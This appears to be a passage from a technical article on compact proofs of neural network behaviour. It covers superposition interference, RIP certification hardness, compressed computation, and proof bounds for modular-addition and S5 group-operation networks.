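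Whether the worst input matters depends on the data and on the claim being proved. The 19 features may never occur together, for example if some indicate French text and others indicate Chinese. A proof could then exclude that set, but it would need a fact about the input distribution as well as the weights. The network may also have learned to give strongly overlapping directions to features that don't occur together, in which case the worst set that actually occurs would cause less interference than the random model predicts.

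If the claim is about average accuracy, rare bad sets of features barely affect it in principle. There are about 10⁷⁸ ways to choose the other 19 features, and under a normal approximation, only about 2 in 10 trillion of them produce enough negative interference to wipe out the signal. But the proof still has to show that the bad sets are rare, and it can't list all 10⁷⁸ sets to do so.

This can be done for a single linear readout. If every set of 19 is equally likely, the variance of the interference depends on the sum of the squared overlaps with the direction being read. This sum equals w₁ᵀ(WWᵀ)w₁ − 1, where the columns of W are the feature directions. WWᵀ is only 1,000 by 1,000, so computing it once and using it for every feature takes about 2 × 10¹¹ multiplications, some 25 times fewer than checking all pairs. The variance is about 0.019. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often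 a quantity with a given variance can be far from its mean, then proves that the interference stays within 0.5 of its mean on at least 92% of inputs. The mean is close to zero and takes little computation to find.

The true figure is above 99.9%, so this bound is loose but far from vacuous. It works because the readout is linear and we know how often each active set occurs. Neither condition usually holds in the middle of a trained network.

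### What depth and nonlinear steps add

Worst-case assumptions about weights loosen a bound much more when the chain of matrices is longer. For L random matrices with inner dimension d, the entrywise bound exceeds the typical entry by a factor of d^((L−1)/2). At a width of 1,000, each avoided multiplication increases this factor about 32 times, so it reaches about 3 × 10¹³ for a chain of ten matrices. With spectral norms, the factor is 2^(L−2) × √d, or about 8,000 for the same chain. This method takes more computation, but its overestimate still roughly doubles with each further matrix.

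These chains consist only of leftovers, but in a real network each layer also has an explained part, which the leftovers perturb. Suppose each of ten layers preserves the size of the signal and adds an error of at most 10% of whatever reaches it. The total error after ten layers can reach 1.1¹⁰ − 1, or 159% of the original signal, if all the errors point the same way, but it is only about 32% if their directions are unrelated. An error of 32% often leaves the answer unchanged, but a proof that must allow for 159% can rarely guarantee anything.

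Filan asked Gross why a proof shouldn't just multiply the matrices out, since this takes far less computation than running the network on every input. Gross agreed that the computation isn't that bad, even for a large network, as long as there is no nonlinear step between the matrices. The matrices then combine into a single matrix that is the same for every input, so the checker can compute it once.

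A ReLU in the middle prevents this. The input determines which neurons the ReLU sets to zero, and each pattern of zeroed neurons gives a different table. A layer of 32 neurons has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, conceivable patterns. Inputs may produce only a few of them, but the proof has to establish which. Gross and Filan agreed that, without some further understanding of the layer, the computation becomes equivalent to running the network on all the inputs.

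The ReLU can stop errors from cancelling, even though it doesn't enlarge any individual error. Two inputs that differ by 0.1 give outputs that differ by at most 0.1, so a triangle-inequality bound still holds after the ReLU. But suppose two neurons should both receive 0 and instead receive 0.1 and −0.1, and the next layer adds their outputs. The errors would cancel without the ReLU, but the ReLU makes the second neuron output 0, so an error of 0.1 remains. A proof that errors cancel in the linear part therefore doesn't show that they cancel after the ReLU.

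Softmax can magnify errors in its inputs because it exponentiates them. The Max-of-K networks divide the raw attention scores by √32 before this step. The true error of 1.85 can change the ratio of attention between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.4, while the shortest proof's bound of 97 allows a factor of nearly 30 million.

This would matter less if someone could give a short reason why the errors stay small, but Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases no short, human-interpretable reason exists. They point to work on randomly initialised networks, where errors can fail to compound even though nobody designed the weights to prevent it. If they are right, the errors do cancel in these cases, but the only way to show this is to compute the cancellation.

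### How hard is it to certify that directions barely overlap?

A proof about superposed features would benefit from one fact about the whole dictionary, namely that any small set of its directions is close to perpendicular. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, has a precise version of this called the restricted isometry property (RIP). Let W have M rows and N columns, one column per direction. W has the property for sparsity s and accuracy δ if

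(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every vector x with at most s nonzero entries. In words, W nearly preserves the length of every sparse combination of features.

Coherence certifies this property only weakly. If the directions have length 1 and coherence μ, then δ is at most (s − 1)μ. Compressed sensing usually needs δ below about 0.41, which this inequality guarantees only for sets of up to three features when the coherence is 0.2, as in the example above. For random directions, the inequality guarantees the property only up to s of about √M, although the property holds up to about M/log N, which is far larger when M is large. A better certificate would have to cover the range in between, but complexity theorists have found strong reasons to doubt that an efficient one exists.

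Bandeira and colleagues proved in *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2013) that testing for RIP is NP-hard, so no efficient test can work on every matrix unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (2014) showed that even approximate certification is hard if a standard conjecture about graphs, the small-set expansion hypothesis, is true. In *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard*, Weed (2017) proved without that conjecture that approximate certification is NP-hard for any accuracy parameter, even when every matrix under consideration either has the property or is far from having it.

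Those worst-case results show that hard matrices exist, but not whether a typical matrix is hard. Wang, Berthet and Plan (2016), in *Average-Case Hardness of RIP Certification*, studied random matrices. They considered efficient certifiers, which may sometimes fail to confirm a good matrix but must never approve a bad one. A random matrix has the property once its number of rows exceeds about k log p/θ², for sparsity k, p columns and accuracy θ. Wang and colleagues argue that efficient certification needs almost k² log p/θ² rows, or k times as many. They assume that detecting an unusually dense region hidden in a random graph is hard.

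*The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (2020) estimates that certification takes time N raised to the power s²/M, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, in the difficult range where s is well above √M but below about M/log N. For a million directions in 10,000 dimensions with 500 active, s²/M is 25, so certification would take on the order of 10¹⁵⁰ operations if those factors are ignored. The lower bound covers any fixed δ between 0 and 1, including all the values compressed sensing needs, whereas the earlier average-case result covered only δ shrinking to zero. The bound comes from an analysis of which low-degree polynomials of the matrix entries could detect a violation, which is respected evidence of hardness but not a proof.

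For trained networks, these results rule out relying on a general-purpose routine to quickly certify that all small sets of directions in any given dictionary are nearly perpendicular. If the directions look random and many more than √M features are active at once, such a routine would probably fail on most dictionaries, including good ones.

These hardness results don't show that any particular trained network lacks a compact proof. A trained dictionary is a single matrix, and training may have given it structure that a certificate can use. The 2014 paper lists as an open question whether the problem is hard for matrices with natural properties such as coherence. The average-case results also concern the running time of an algorithm that receives only the matrix, whereas a compact proof may include a hint, however long it took to find. Naming the offending directions is enough to show that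 a dictionary violates RIP, but no comparably short hint is known that would confirm RIP for an arbitrary matrix.

RIP is also stronger than many proofs need. It covers every sparse combination of features, including those that no input produces, and it constrains how features combine with one another as well as how they affect a single readout. For the linear readout above, a checker can find the exact worst set of features by sorting the overlaps. The hardness results matter more when a proof has to control many features jointly, for instance to bound the length of an activation over every possible active set.

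The hardness results also don't explain the difficulty at the sizes in the worked example. With 20 active features in 1,000 dimensions, s²/M is 0.4, well outside the range that the 2020 paper identifies as hard. The obstacle there is that checking all pairs takes 5 × 10¹² multiplications, while a single pass through the dictionary takes 10⁸. Both count as efficient in complexity theory, but the larger number may be too many for a compact proof of a large network. Gross told Filan that certifying random directions faster than pair by pair would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science, and that the practical alternative is to choose the directions systematically instead of at random.

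## Does the noise in these proofs come from superposition, and is it really noise?

Only some of the noise in these proofs has to come from superposition. A Max-of-K network can't copy 64 tokens through 32 dimensions without some interference, but the attention error that spoils the shortest proofs would probably exist in a wider network too. That error also isn't quite random. In another toy network, a term that looked like noise accounted for all of the network's apparent success.

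Gross and colleagues describe their error terms as "structureless" and don't trace them to superposition. The word reflects what they know about the network, since a part counts as noise if they can't find a pattern in it that would help them bound it. Superposition is only one possible source of such parts.

### Idle numbers, interference and missed structure

Gross described two kinds of noise to Filan. One consists of many small numbers that roughly average out to zero and do nothing anywhere in the network. The other comes from circuits that do important work elsewhere, but not in the computation the proof covers. Only the second kind is interference in the strict sense, because interference requires another feature's signal to affect the reading. Further training could in principle remove the first kind, but it can't remove the second without breaking the circuits that produce it.

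A third possibility is that the explanation is incomplete, and the leftover is part of the computation it was meant to cover. In principle, we could tell the three cases apart by deleting the leftover and checking what stops working.

| What the leftover is | Delete it from this computation only | Delete it from the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Idle numbers | No loss | No loss |
| Another circuit's work (interference) | No loss, perhaps a small gain | Another ability suffers |
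| A missed part of this computation | This ability suffers | This ability suffers |

A leftover can turn out to be harmless in this test while a proof still has no way to bound it with little computation.

### Copying 64 tokens through 32 dimensions

The OV circuit copies the attended token to the output, so its table should ideally be a multiple of the identity matrix, with one large number for the right answer in each row and zeros elsewhere. For 64 tokens, such a matrix has rank 64. The OV table is a product of matrices with an inner dimension of 32, so its rank is at most 32 and it can't have this form.

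Suppose we want the right answer to score 22 points above every other answer, which is the average lead in the trained networks. Only differences within a row matter, so we can let the network add any constant to each row. Even then, a table of rank 32 must miss the target by a root mean square of at least 22 × √31 / 64 ≈ 1.9 points per entry. Attending to one token must therefore move other tokens' scores by amounts unrelated to the task, which is interference with each token's identity as a feature.

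The token directions themselves face a similar limit. The formula for minimum coherence given earlier, known as the Welch bound, covers only the worst pair, but Shi and colleagues also give a stronger form that covers all pairs of directions together. The argument takes four steps:

1. Write the inner products of the 64 directions in a 64 by 64 table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to 64.
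2. The directions lie in 32 dimensions, so at most 32 eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all 32 equal 2, which gives 128.
3. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. The diagonal contributes 64 of the 128.
4. At least 64 remains for the 4,032 entries off the diagonal. Their root mean square is therefore at least √(64/4,032) ≈ 0.126.

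So the typical overlap, not only the largest, must be at least 0.126 in this sense. A network can reduce the error by reading tokens along different directions from the ones it stores them in. Shi and colleagues show that, for evenly spread directions and features that vary independently, the best linear readout of this kind divides the squared error by the number of features per dimension, which is 2 here. Even the best linear readout can't remove the error, because the limit on rank still applies.

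The network can still answer correctly despite this, since the right answer only has to score highest. Two dimensions would be enough for that. If the 64 tokens were spaced evenly around a circle, each direction would have a larger inner product with itself than with any other, but its lead over its neighbours would be only about 0.5% of the score. The other dimensions allow much larger leads.

### The attention error does not need superposition

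The rank argument doesn't show that the error in the attention scores is also interference. The QK circuit only has to read a token's size, not distinguish all 64 tokens, and one direction is enough to represent size. A network could reserve one of its 32 dimensions for size and use the other 31 for identity. Its attention scores would then contain no error, however much the identity directions overlapped.

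The trained networks didn't do this exactly. Their attention error combines leftovers from the token embeddings with leftovers from the query and key matrices. The embedding leftovers probably contain information that the OV circuit uses, because that circuit reads token identity from the same lists of 32 values, and the two pieces the researchers removed are too few to support copying with such large leads. But the query and key matrices are used only to compute attention scores. Their leftovers let identity information into a computation that doesn't need it, and training could probably remove them without harming the copying.

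If this is right, the attention error arises when idle weights read information that is useful elsewhere. Those weights may be left over from the random starting point, since an error of a quarter of a step in token size puts little pressure on training to remove them. This is an inference from the architecture, and Gross and colleagues did not test it. A test could retrain the networks with 64 or more dimensions, enough to give every token a perpendicular direction. If the attention error stayed about the same size, a shortage of dimensions couldn't be its cause.

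Features can also mix in other toy networks that have at least as many dimensions as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on such networks, where random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activations can keep them there.

### Is the attention error random?

The noise is close to random, but not entirely. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftover entries with random values, the error averaged 1.31, compared with 1.85 for the real entries. They did this 100 times with values drawn from the real entries without replacement, and 100 times with values drawn from a normal distribution, which the real entries roughly follow. Both methods gave the same average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 or 0.14, so the real error is about four standard deviations higher.

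Drawing from the real entries changes only their arrangement, so the excess must come from how the entries are arranged. Gross and colleagues found that the errors are larger when both the last token and the attended token are large. They suggest that this reflects the training data. If the largest of four random tokens is 60, the next largest is about 15 lower on average, but if the largest is 8, the gap is only about 2. An attention error of a given size is therefore less likely to change the answer when the tokens are large, so training would do less to reduce it.

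This test covers one network. Across all 151 networks, the true error averages 1.99, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The sizes of the leftover matrices hardly differ between networks, so random values would give an error of roughly 1.3 in most of them. The excess over random is therefore probably common, though it must vary a good deal.

Another check found almost no structure in the error table. If the rows shared a pattern, subtracting the average row from each would tighten the bound, but this lowered it only from 5.67 to 5.66 because the average row is close to zero. Leftover error can therefore look structureless in one test and not in another.

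The structure the researchers found doesn't explain why the error is small, because it makes the error larger than it would be by chance. Assuming random weights would give an estimate of 1.31, which is about 30% too low. That underestimate would be harmless here, because both the estimate and the actual error are far below one step in token size, but it could matter in a network with a smaller margin.

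The attention error does nothing useful, and replacing it with random values would have little effect, but a short proof still can't bound it well. The researchers have suggested that such cases are uncommon. In other toy networks, including ones trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock), they replaced what a proof treated as noise with random values. The results worsened steeply as the proofs became more compact, much as the proved bounds do. They concluded that only a narrow range of explanations leaves structureless noise that a short proof can't bound, though they called this evidence very preliminary.

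If that holds more widely, a weak bound usually means the explanation is incomplete. The researchers found some support for this in causal scrubbing, a test that replaces activations with those from other inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent. They say such tests suggest that many existing explanations don't capture enough of a network's behaviour.

### Errors that stay small in random networks

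Gross and colleagues guess that errors often stay small without a short explanation, citing *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni and colleagues, 2024), which describes networks that use shared neurons to compute many logical functions at once.

Their basic construction takes a list of features that are each on or off and computes the AND of every pair. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so after the ReLU it is active only if at least two of its features are on. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, we average the neurons connected to both. Other features can also activate these neurons, which causes interference. If few features are on at once, this happens rarely enough that the average stays close to the right value.

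Repeating this over many layers would let the errors grow, so Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with correction layers, which use ReLUs to push values near 0 back to 0 and values near 1 back to 1. The features are still in superposition, so each one picks up errors from others that share its neurons, but these errors mostly cancel because the weights have independent random signs. If the number of active features s stays below the cube root of the width d, the signal is about √(d/s), while the error stays roughly constant apart from logarithmic factors. For a width of 1,000 and 10 active features, the signal is around ten times the error, ignoring constants and logarithms.

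In this way, a network whose width grows as n^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors, can imitate a logical circuit of width n when the number of active features is fixed. The guarantee holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

This result supports Gross and colleagues' guess in one respect. The argument shows that nearly every random draw of the weights works, but a compact proof has to establish that one particular set of weights works, and that set could be one of the exceptions.

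In other respects the support is weaker. The correction layers are designed, with only some of their weights random, and they have a short explanation, which is that they round each feature to 0 or 1. But the claim that the errors reaching them are small enough to round away lacks a short proof. Hänni and colleagues have a different result for ordinary random networks. In a suitable random network with one hidden layer, someone who knows the weights can read off the AND of every pair of features, with an error that shrinks as 1/√m for m neurons. This result does not address whether errors compound over many layers.

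Superposition doesn't make such errors inevitable either. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) designed networks that compute chosen ANDs without error as long as at most two features are active. Each stage recovers exact values and encodes them again, so any number of stages can be chained without errors accumulating. But training isn't guaranteed to find these weights.

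### When the noise carries the performance

Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Such a network would have an average squared error of about 0.083 per active feature if it used one neuron for each of 50 features and ignored the rest, because an ignored feature between −1 and 1 has an average squared error of 1/6 and half of the features are ignored. The trained network had a lower error and seemed to treat all 100 features alike, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons.

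Bhagat and colleagues disputed this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The network's inputs passed through a fixed embedding, which gave each feature a random direction in 1,000 dimensions. There was ample room for 100 perpendicular directions, but random ones overlap slightly. A connection around the neurons carried the embedded input straight to the output, along with the traces that each feature leaves in the readings of others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that training the 50 neurons in this setting is equivalent to training them alone on the target

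y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where x is the list of 100 features and M is a matrix made from the overlaps between their directions. M is therefore interference, and Braun and colleagues had supposed that the connection which introduces it only helped with training.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this by varying the size of M. With M set to zero, the trained network no longer beat the simple solution. As the typical entry of M grew from zero, the error fell almost in proportion, reached its lowest point when the typical entry was near 0.03, then rose again. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the error immediately rose to the level of the simple solution or above. The neurons also mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions in which M was strongest.

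M came from random numbers, and replacing it with a different kind of random matrix gave similar results after retraining. But M was the same for every input during training, so the network could learn to fit it, and a term the network has adapted to can matter even if it was random to begin with. Drawing a new M after training, without letting the network adapt, would presumably have hurt performance, which is why the replacement test on the Max-of-K networks is informative.

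The evidence has gaps. Bhagat and colleagues built a set of weights directly from M that also beat the simple solution, but it didn't match the trained network. They also hadn't fully worked out how the trained network operates. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs and have no error bars.

Shi and colleagues describe a follow-up by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) that removed M and changed the training objective instead. Trained on squared error, the network again computed half of the features and dropped the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, it spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 features. It used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons for each feature, and each neuron for 10 to 12 features.

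This time the researchers could show what the shared weights were doing. In every pair of features they tried, moving the first feature's pattern of activity to the neurons assigned to the second also moved the network's strongest output to the second. They could also describe a version of the weights using only the assignment of features to neurons and three numbers. Its loss was at most 1.13 times that of the trained network, while simple baselines were 26 to 56 times worse. Someone who didn't know the assignment might have mistaken these weights for structureless noise.

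### What would separate interference from undiscovered structure?

Shi and colleagues split a feature's reading into signal, interference, and a residual for everything the list of features leaves out. The split is exact when all the feature directions are known. In a trained network, researchers have to estimate the directions, and interference from any feature they miss goes into the residual, where it looks the same as idle noise.

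Finding a readable feature in the residual wouldn't show that the network uses it. The result for random networks shows that even an untrained layer can make the AND of every pair of features readable. Shi and colleagues argue that researchers also need evidence about what the rest of the network does with the feature. The experiment that moved activity from one feature's neurons to another's provides some evidence of this kind, because the output changed as the explanation predicted.

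*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) treats the dispute over compressed computation as a question about how a trained network keeps its features readable. It proposes a measurement to identify which kind of readout a network maintains and applies it to the disputed models. It also cites Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who perturbed the activations of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in individual features. If trained networks do correct interference in this way, a proof might only need to show that the errors entering each layer are small enough for that layer to correct, rather than track how they grow through the whole network.

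## Does explaining a nonlinear layer shorten the proof?

Explaining a nonlinear layer does shorten the proof in the small networks that researchers have tried. Without some explanation of a ReLU layer, a checker has to run it on every input. Gross told Filan that nonlinear steps seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress. Two studies explain what such a layer computes and use the explanation in a proof. One bounds the error of a layer with a single pass over its neurons, but the bound is loose. The other proves accuracies near 100% for about half of its networks, in a third of the time brute force takes.

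### Adding numbers as angles

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Each network is a one-layer transformer with attention fixed at ½ for every token, which leaves a linear embedding, 512 ReLU neurons and a linear output. The networks add all 3,481 possible pairs correctly.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) and Zhong and colleagues (2023) had already worked out which quantities enter and leave the neurons in networks like these. To find out what the neurons did in between, Zhong and colleagues ran every input, which describes the layer but doesn't compress it. The algorithm they found, which they called the "pizza" algorithm, has four steps:

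1. The network places each number on a circle. At frequency 12, for example, moving from one number to the next turns the point by 12/59 of a full circle. If k is this angle in radians, the number a becomes the point (cos ka, sin ka).
2. The attention averages the points for a and b. Their midpoint lies at the average angle, k(a + b)/2, or directly opposite it, and its distance from the centre is |cos(k(a − b)/2)|.
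3. The neurons double the angle to k(a + b). This also makes the "directly opposite" case harmless, because half a turn doubled is a full turn.
4. The output layer compares the result with the angle kc of each possible answer c. The score is |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

A single frequency would be unreliable because the second-highest score would be only 0.6% below the right answer's, and the scores would be close to zero for pairs whose midpoint is near the centre. The networks therefore add up the scores from several frequencies. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

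### Neurons as slices of an integral

Step 3 was the black box because nobody had explained how a layer of ReLUs doubles an angle. Yip and colleagues explained it by examining the weights. For most neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the neuron's input, and the same frequency accounts for more than 98% of the variance in its output weights. The neurons therefore fall into groups, one for each frequency.

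Within a group, each neuron has an input phase φ, which sets the angle at which it responds most strongly, and an output phase, which sets the answers it favours. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, and the input phases lie fairly evenly around the circle. Leaving aside the distance of the midpoint from the centre, the group adds the following to the score of answer c:

Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

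Here wᵢ is the weight of neuron i. With many evenly spread neurons, this sum approximates an integral over all phases from −π to π, and the integral has a simple exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

To see why, write θ for k(a + b)/2 + φ. The integral covers a full turn, so it doesn't matter where it starts, and it becomes

∫ ReLU[cos θ] cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)) dθ

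Expanding the second cosine gives one term with cos 2θ and one with sin 2θ. The sine term integrates to zero because its values at θ and −θ cancel. The cosine term integrates to ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), since the integral of ReLU[cos θ] cos 2θ is ⅔. If the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, the sign inside the ReLU flips, but the integral stays the same.

So the layer doubles the angle by estimating the area under a curve as in a first calculus course, with one rectangle per neuron.

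### A bound from one pass over the neurons

A proof has to show that the sum stays close to the integral for every a, b and c, without trying them all. Yip and colleagues first split the ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 half is linear, so a checker can multiply out its matrices. For the other half, the curve is

h(φ) = |cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)| cos(kc + 2φ)

Its integral is 4/3 × cos(k(a + b − c)), which has an average size of 0.85.

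The bound relies on a limit to how steep this curve can be. If α and β are the two angles in the formula, the product rule gives a slope of at most |sin α||cos β| + 2|cos α||sin β|. This sum never exceeds 2, so the same limit holds for every a, b and c.

Now place the rectangles side by side in order of phase. Neuron i covers a box of width wᵢ, and its rectangle has height h(φᵢ). At a point x in the box, the curve can differ from that height by at most 2|x − φᵢ|, so

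|integral − sum| ≤ Σᵢ ∫ 2|x − φᵢ| dx, with x running over box i

A box of width w centred on its phase contributes w²/2, and one away from its phase contributes more. The right-hand side contains only weights and phases, so one pass over the neurons covers all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c. A further term allows for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. The printed formula for the boxes appears to swap the cases where the phase lies inside and outside its box. The reported bounds are valid only if the code handles these two cases correctly.

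Yip and colleagues divide the errors by 0.85, so a relative error of 1 is no better than predicting zero every time.

| Frequency | True relative error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

### Why the bound is still loose

The proved bounds are 11 to 16 times the true errors. Some of that gap comes from using the steepest possible slope everywhere, and some comes from the layout of the boxes. The phases at frequency 12 are 0.054 apart on average, which corresponds to about 116 neurons. If these neurons had equal boxes centred on their phases, the box term would be about 0.17 before dividing by 0.85, whereas the reported value is 0.59.

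In the trained network, some stretches of the circle have too much weight for their length and others too little, so the sum counts the curve too heavily in one stretch and too lightly in the next. These errors partly cancel, because the curve changes little between neighbouring stretches. The bound takes the absolute value of the error at every point before adding, so it counts both errors in full. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently, and their attempt to work with the uneven density directly gave a bound that was too crude to use. The triangle inequality loosens the bound here, as it did with the leftover matrices, even though the researchers know what the layer computes.

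A relative error below 1 shows that the integral predicts the layer's output better than zero would, but it doesn't show that the network answers correctly. As a rough check, if all four frequencies contribute equally and at full strength, the right answer leads the closest wrong one by about 2.8. The true errors could reduce that lead by at most 0.3, but the proved bounds allow a reduction of up to 3.7, which is enough to put the wrong answer ahead.

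The bound also omits some small terms, including the neurons' biases and the connection that carries the input around the layer. Yip and colleagues leave these terms to future work, along with checking the whole network in linear time. Their result bounds the main part of one layer's computation, whereas the proofs for the Max-of-K networks bounded accuracy.

### How many networks fit the account?

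Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, apart from neurons dominated by a constant. Another 27 had mismatches at fewer than 10 of their 512 neurons. Fewer networks met the other conditions in the account. Of the 100 matching networks, 78 had a close relation between input and output phases at every key frequency, and 54 met the test for roughly even spacing.

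The 100 matching networks contain 358 frequency groups, and in 295 of these groups the true errors were all below 0.1. The median proved bound for those 295 groups was 0.40 (0.47 on the relative scale used in the table), compared with 0.85 for the naive prediction of zero. This median covers only groups where the sum was already close to the integral, so it shows that the proof method works when the explanation is right, but not how often the explanation is right.

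### Small components with a job

The account above predicts that the network's scores follow the pizza formula, which includes the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. Yip and colleagues fitted that formula to the scores, and it explained 86% of the variance. A simpler formula without the factor, which Nanda and colleagues had proposed for their "clock" algorithm, explained 98%. The account was therefore incomplete, although it correctly described the largest component of nearly every neuron.

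To locate the discrepancy, the researchers examined the |x|/2 half of the ReLU alone. Its contribution fitted the pizza formula at 99% and the clock formula at 85%. The discrepancy therefore came from the linear half, which integrates to zero at a neuron's main frequency.

It came from each neuron's second-largest frequency, which is almost always twice the main one. For neurons of frequency 12 it is 24, and for neurons of frequency 22 it is 15, because 44 and 15 add up to 59 and a cosine is the same for both. The input phase also follows a rule, as it is about twice the main phase plus half a turn. Putting this component through the same kind of integral gives a contribution proportional to

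−cos(k(a − b)) × cos(k(a + b − c))

The main component is weakest when cos(k(a − b)/2) is near zero. At that point cos(k(a − b)) is near −1, so the extra contribution from the secondary frequency is positive and favours the right answer most strongly.

For most neurons, everything outside the main frequency accounts for less than 4% of the input variance, so it would be easy to dismiss as noise. Measuring accuracy might not reveal the mistake, because Yip and colleagues say the network would still work with the |x|/2 half alone. The loss would be higher, since the right answer would have a smaller lead on some pairs. By the deletion test described earlier, this leftover is a missed part of the computation rather than interference or idle numbers. About 84% of neurons across the other networks have the same doubled frequency. However, the researchers found no pattern in the phases of the fourth-largest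 component.

The finding also weakens the contrast between the two algorithms, because a network built on the pizza algorithm can produce scores closer to the clock formula. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues that they are two versions of a single mechanism.

### Multiplying group elements

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024) applied the method to group operations, a harder kind of arithmetic. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Their main example is S₅, the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must output xy, the single rearrangement equivalent to the two combined. They trained 100 networks on this task, each with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

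Their explanation uses representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every rearrangement, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the rearrangements. One representation of S₅ acts on a space of four dimensions that contains five evenly spaced vectors, and its matrices permute these vectors just as the rearrangements permute the five objects. In the idealised network, each neuron corresponds to a pair of such vectors, b and b′, and the score of answer z is

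−Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′]

The sum runs over all 25 pairs, and all these neurons share the vector a. A network usually combines several circuits of this form, with different representations.

Changing x or y only reorders the vectors b and b′, which does not affect the sum because it includes every pair of them. The score therefore depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x and y⁻¹ undoes y. For the right answer, z = xy, this combination always leaves the objects where they were. The right answer therefore has the same lead for every x and y, and a checker can find that lead by running the idealised network on one pair of x and y instead of all 14,400.

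This is a strong example of using an explanation to handle a nonlinear layer. But each neuron in these networks belongs to one representation, just as each neuron in the addition networks is mostly used for one frequency. Neither study tests a layer in which many unrelated features share neurons, so neither shows that an explanation can deal with heavy interference.

### The idealised network and the distance to it

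A trained network only approximates these formulas, so the proof finds the margin by which the idealised network gives the right answer and bounds how far the trained network's scores can be from the idealised ones. The checker counts every pair of inputs for which the margin is larger than this bound.

Wu and colleagues bound the distance by comparing the two networks' weights and neuron activations. For a given x and y, no score can differ by more than the sum of these three terms:

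- the longest row of the difference between the two output matrices, times the length of the trained network's list of activations
- the longest row of the idealised output matrix, times the length of the difference between the two lists of activations
- the largest difference between the biases

The checker also computes the exact difference for the right answer. It saves time by not computing the other 119 scores. With m neurons and a group of size n, brute force takes on the order of mn³ operations and the proof takes on the order of mn². At this size (n = 120), the proof took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20 seconds, so the speedup was much smaller than a factor of 120.

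The checker still computes the activations for all 14,400 pairs. The explanation reduces the idealised half of the proof to a single run, but computing the distance takes most of the remaining time. Wu and colleagues also derive a looser bound on the distance that takes only mn operations to compute, but they don't use it in their accuracy proof.

The addition study has the same two parts. The integral identity shows that the idealised layer doubles angles, and the rectangles bound how far the trained layer is from the idealised one.

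Some papers prove results only for idealised networks. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) shows that idealised ReLU networks for modular addition, with random phases, almost surely reach perfect accuracy as their width goes to infinity. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for networks in which the two inputs have independent phases and the output phase is their sum. These theorems show that the algorithm works in very wide networks, but they give no guarantee for any particular set of trained weights.

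### Where the group proof failed

The proof gave a bound near 100% for roughly half of the 100 networks and 0% for most of the others. The mean bound was 50.4%, although every network was almost perfectly accurate. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 55 networks fitted their explanation. The mean bound for those 55 was 91.7%, which accounts for all of the overall mean.

The other 45 networks did not fit the explanation, in one of two ways. In some, the vector a varied between neurons, so reordering the sum no longer gave the same score. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had found a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron, so the sum was incomplete. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the addition networks approximate an integral.

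The explanation fitted fewer networks on other groups, failing for 48% of those trained on the rearrangements of four objects and 78% of those trained on A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects. The researchers also tried to bound the cross-entropy loss, which takes the network's confidence into account, but neither of their two methods gave a meaningful result.

In the networks that fit the explanation, replacing all the trained weights with idealised ones always lowered the loss. The differences between the trained and idealised weights were therefore slightly harmful noise, and the proof usually worked despite them. In the other networks, structure that the explanation didn't cover got in the way of the proof.

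### What the proofs revealed about earlier explanations

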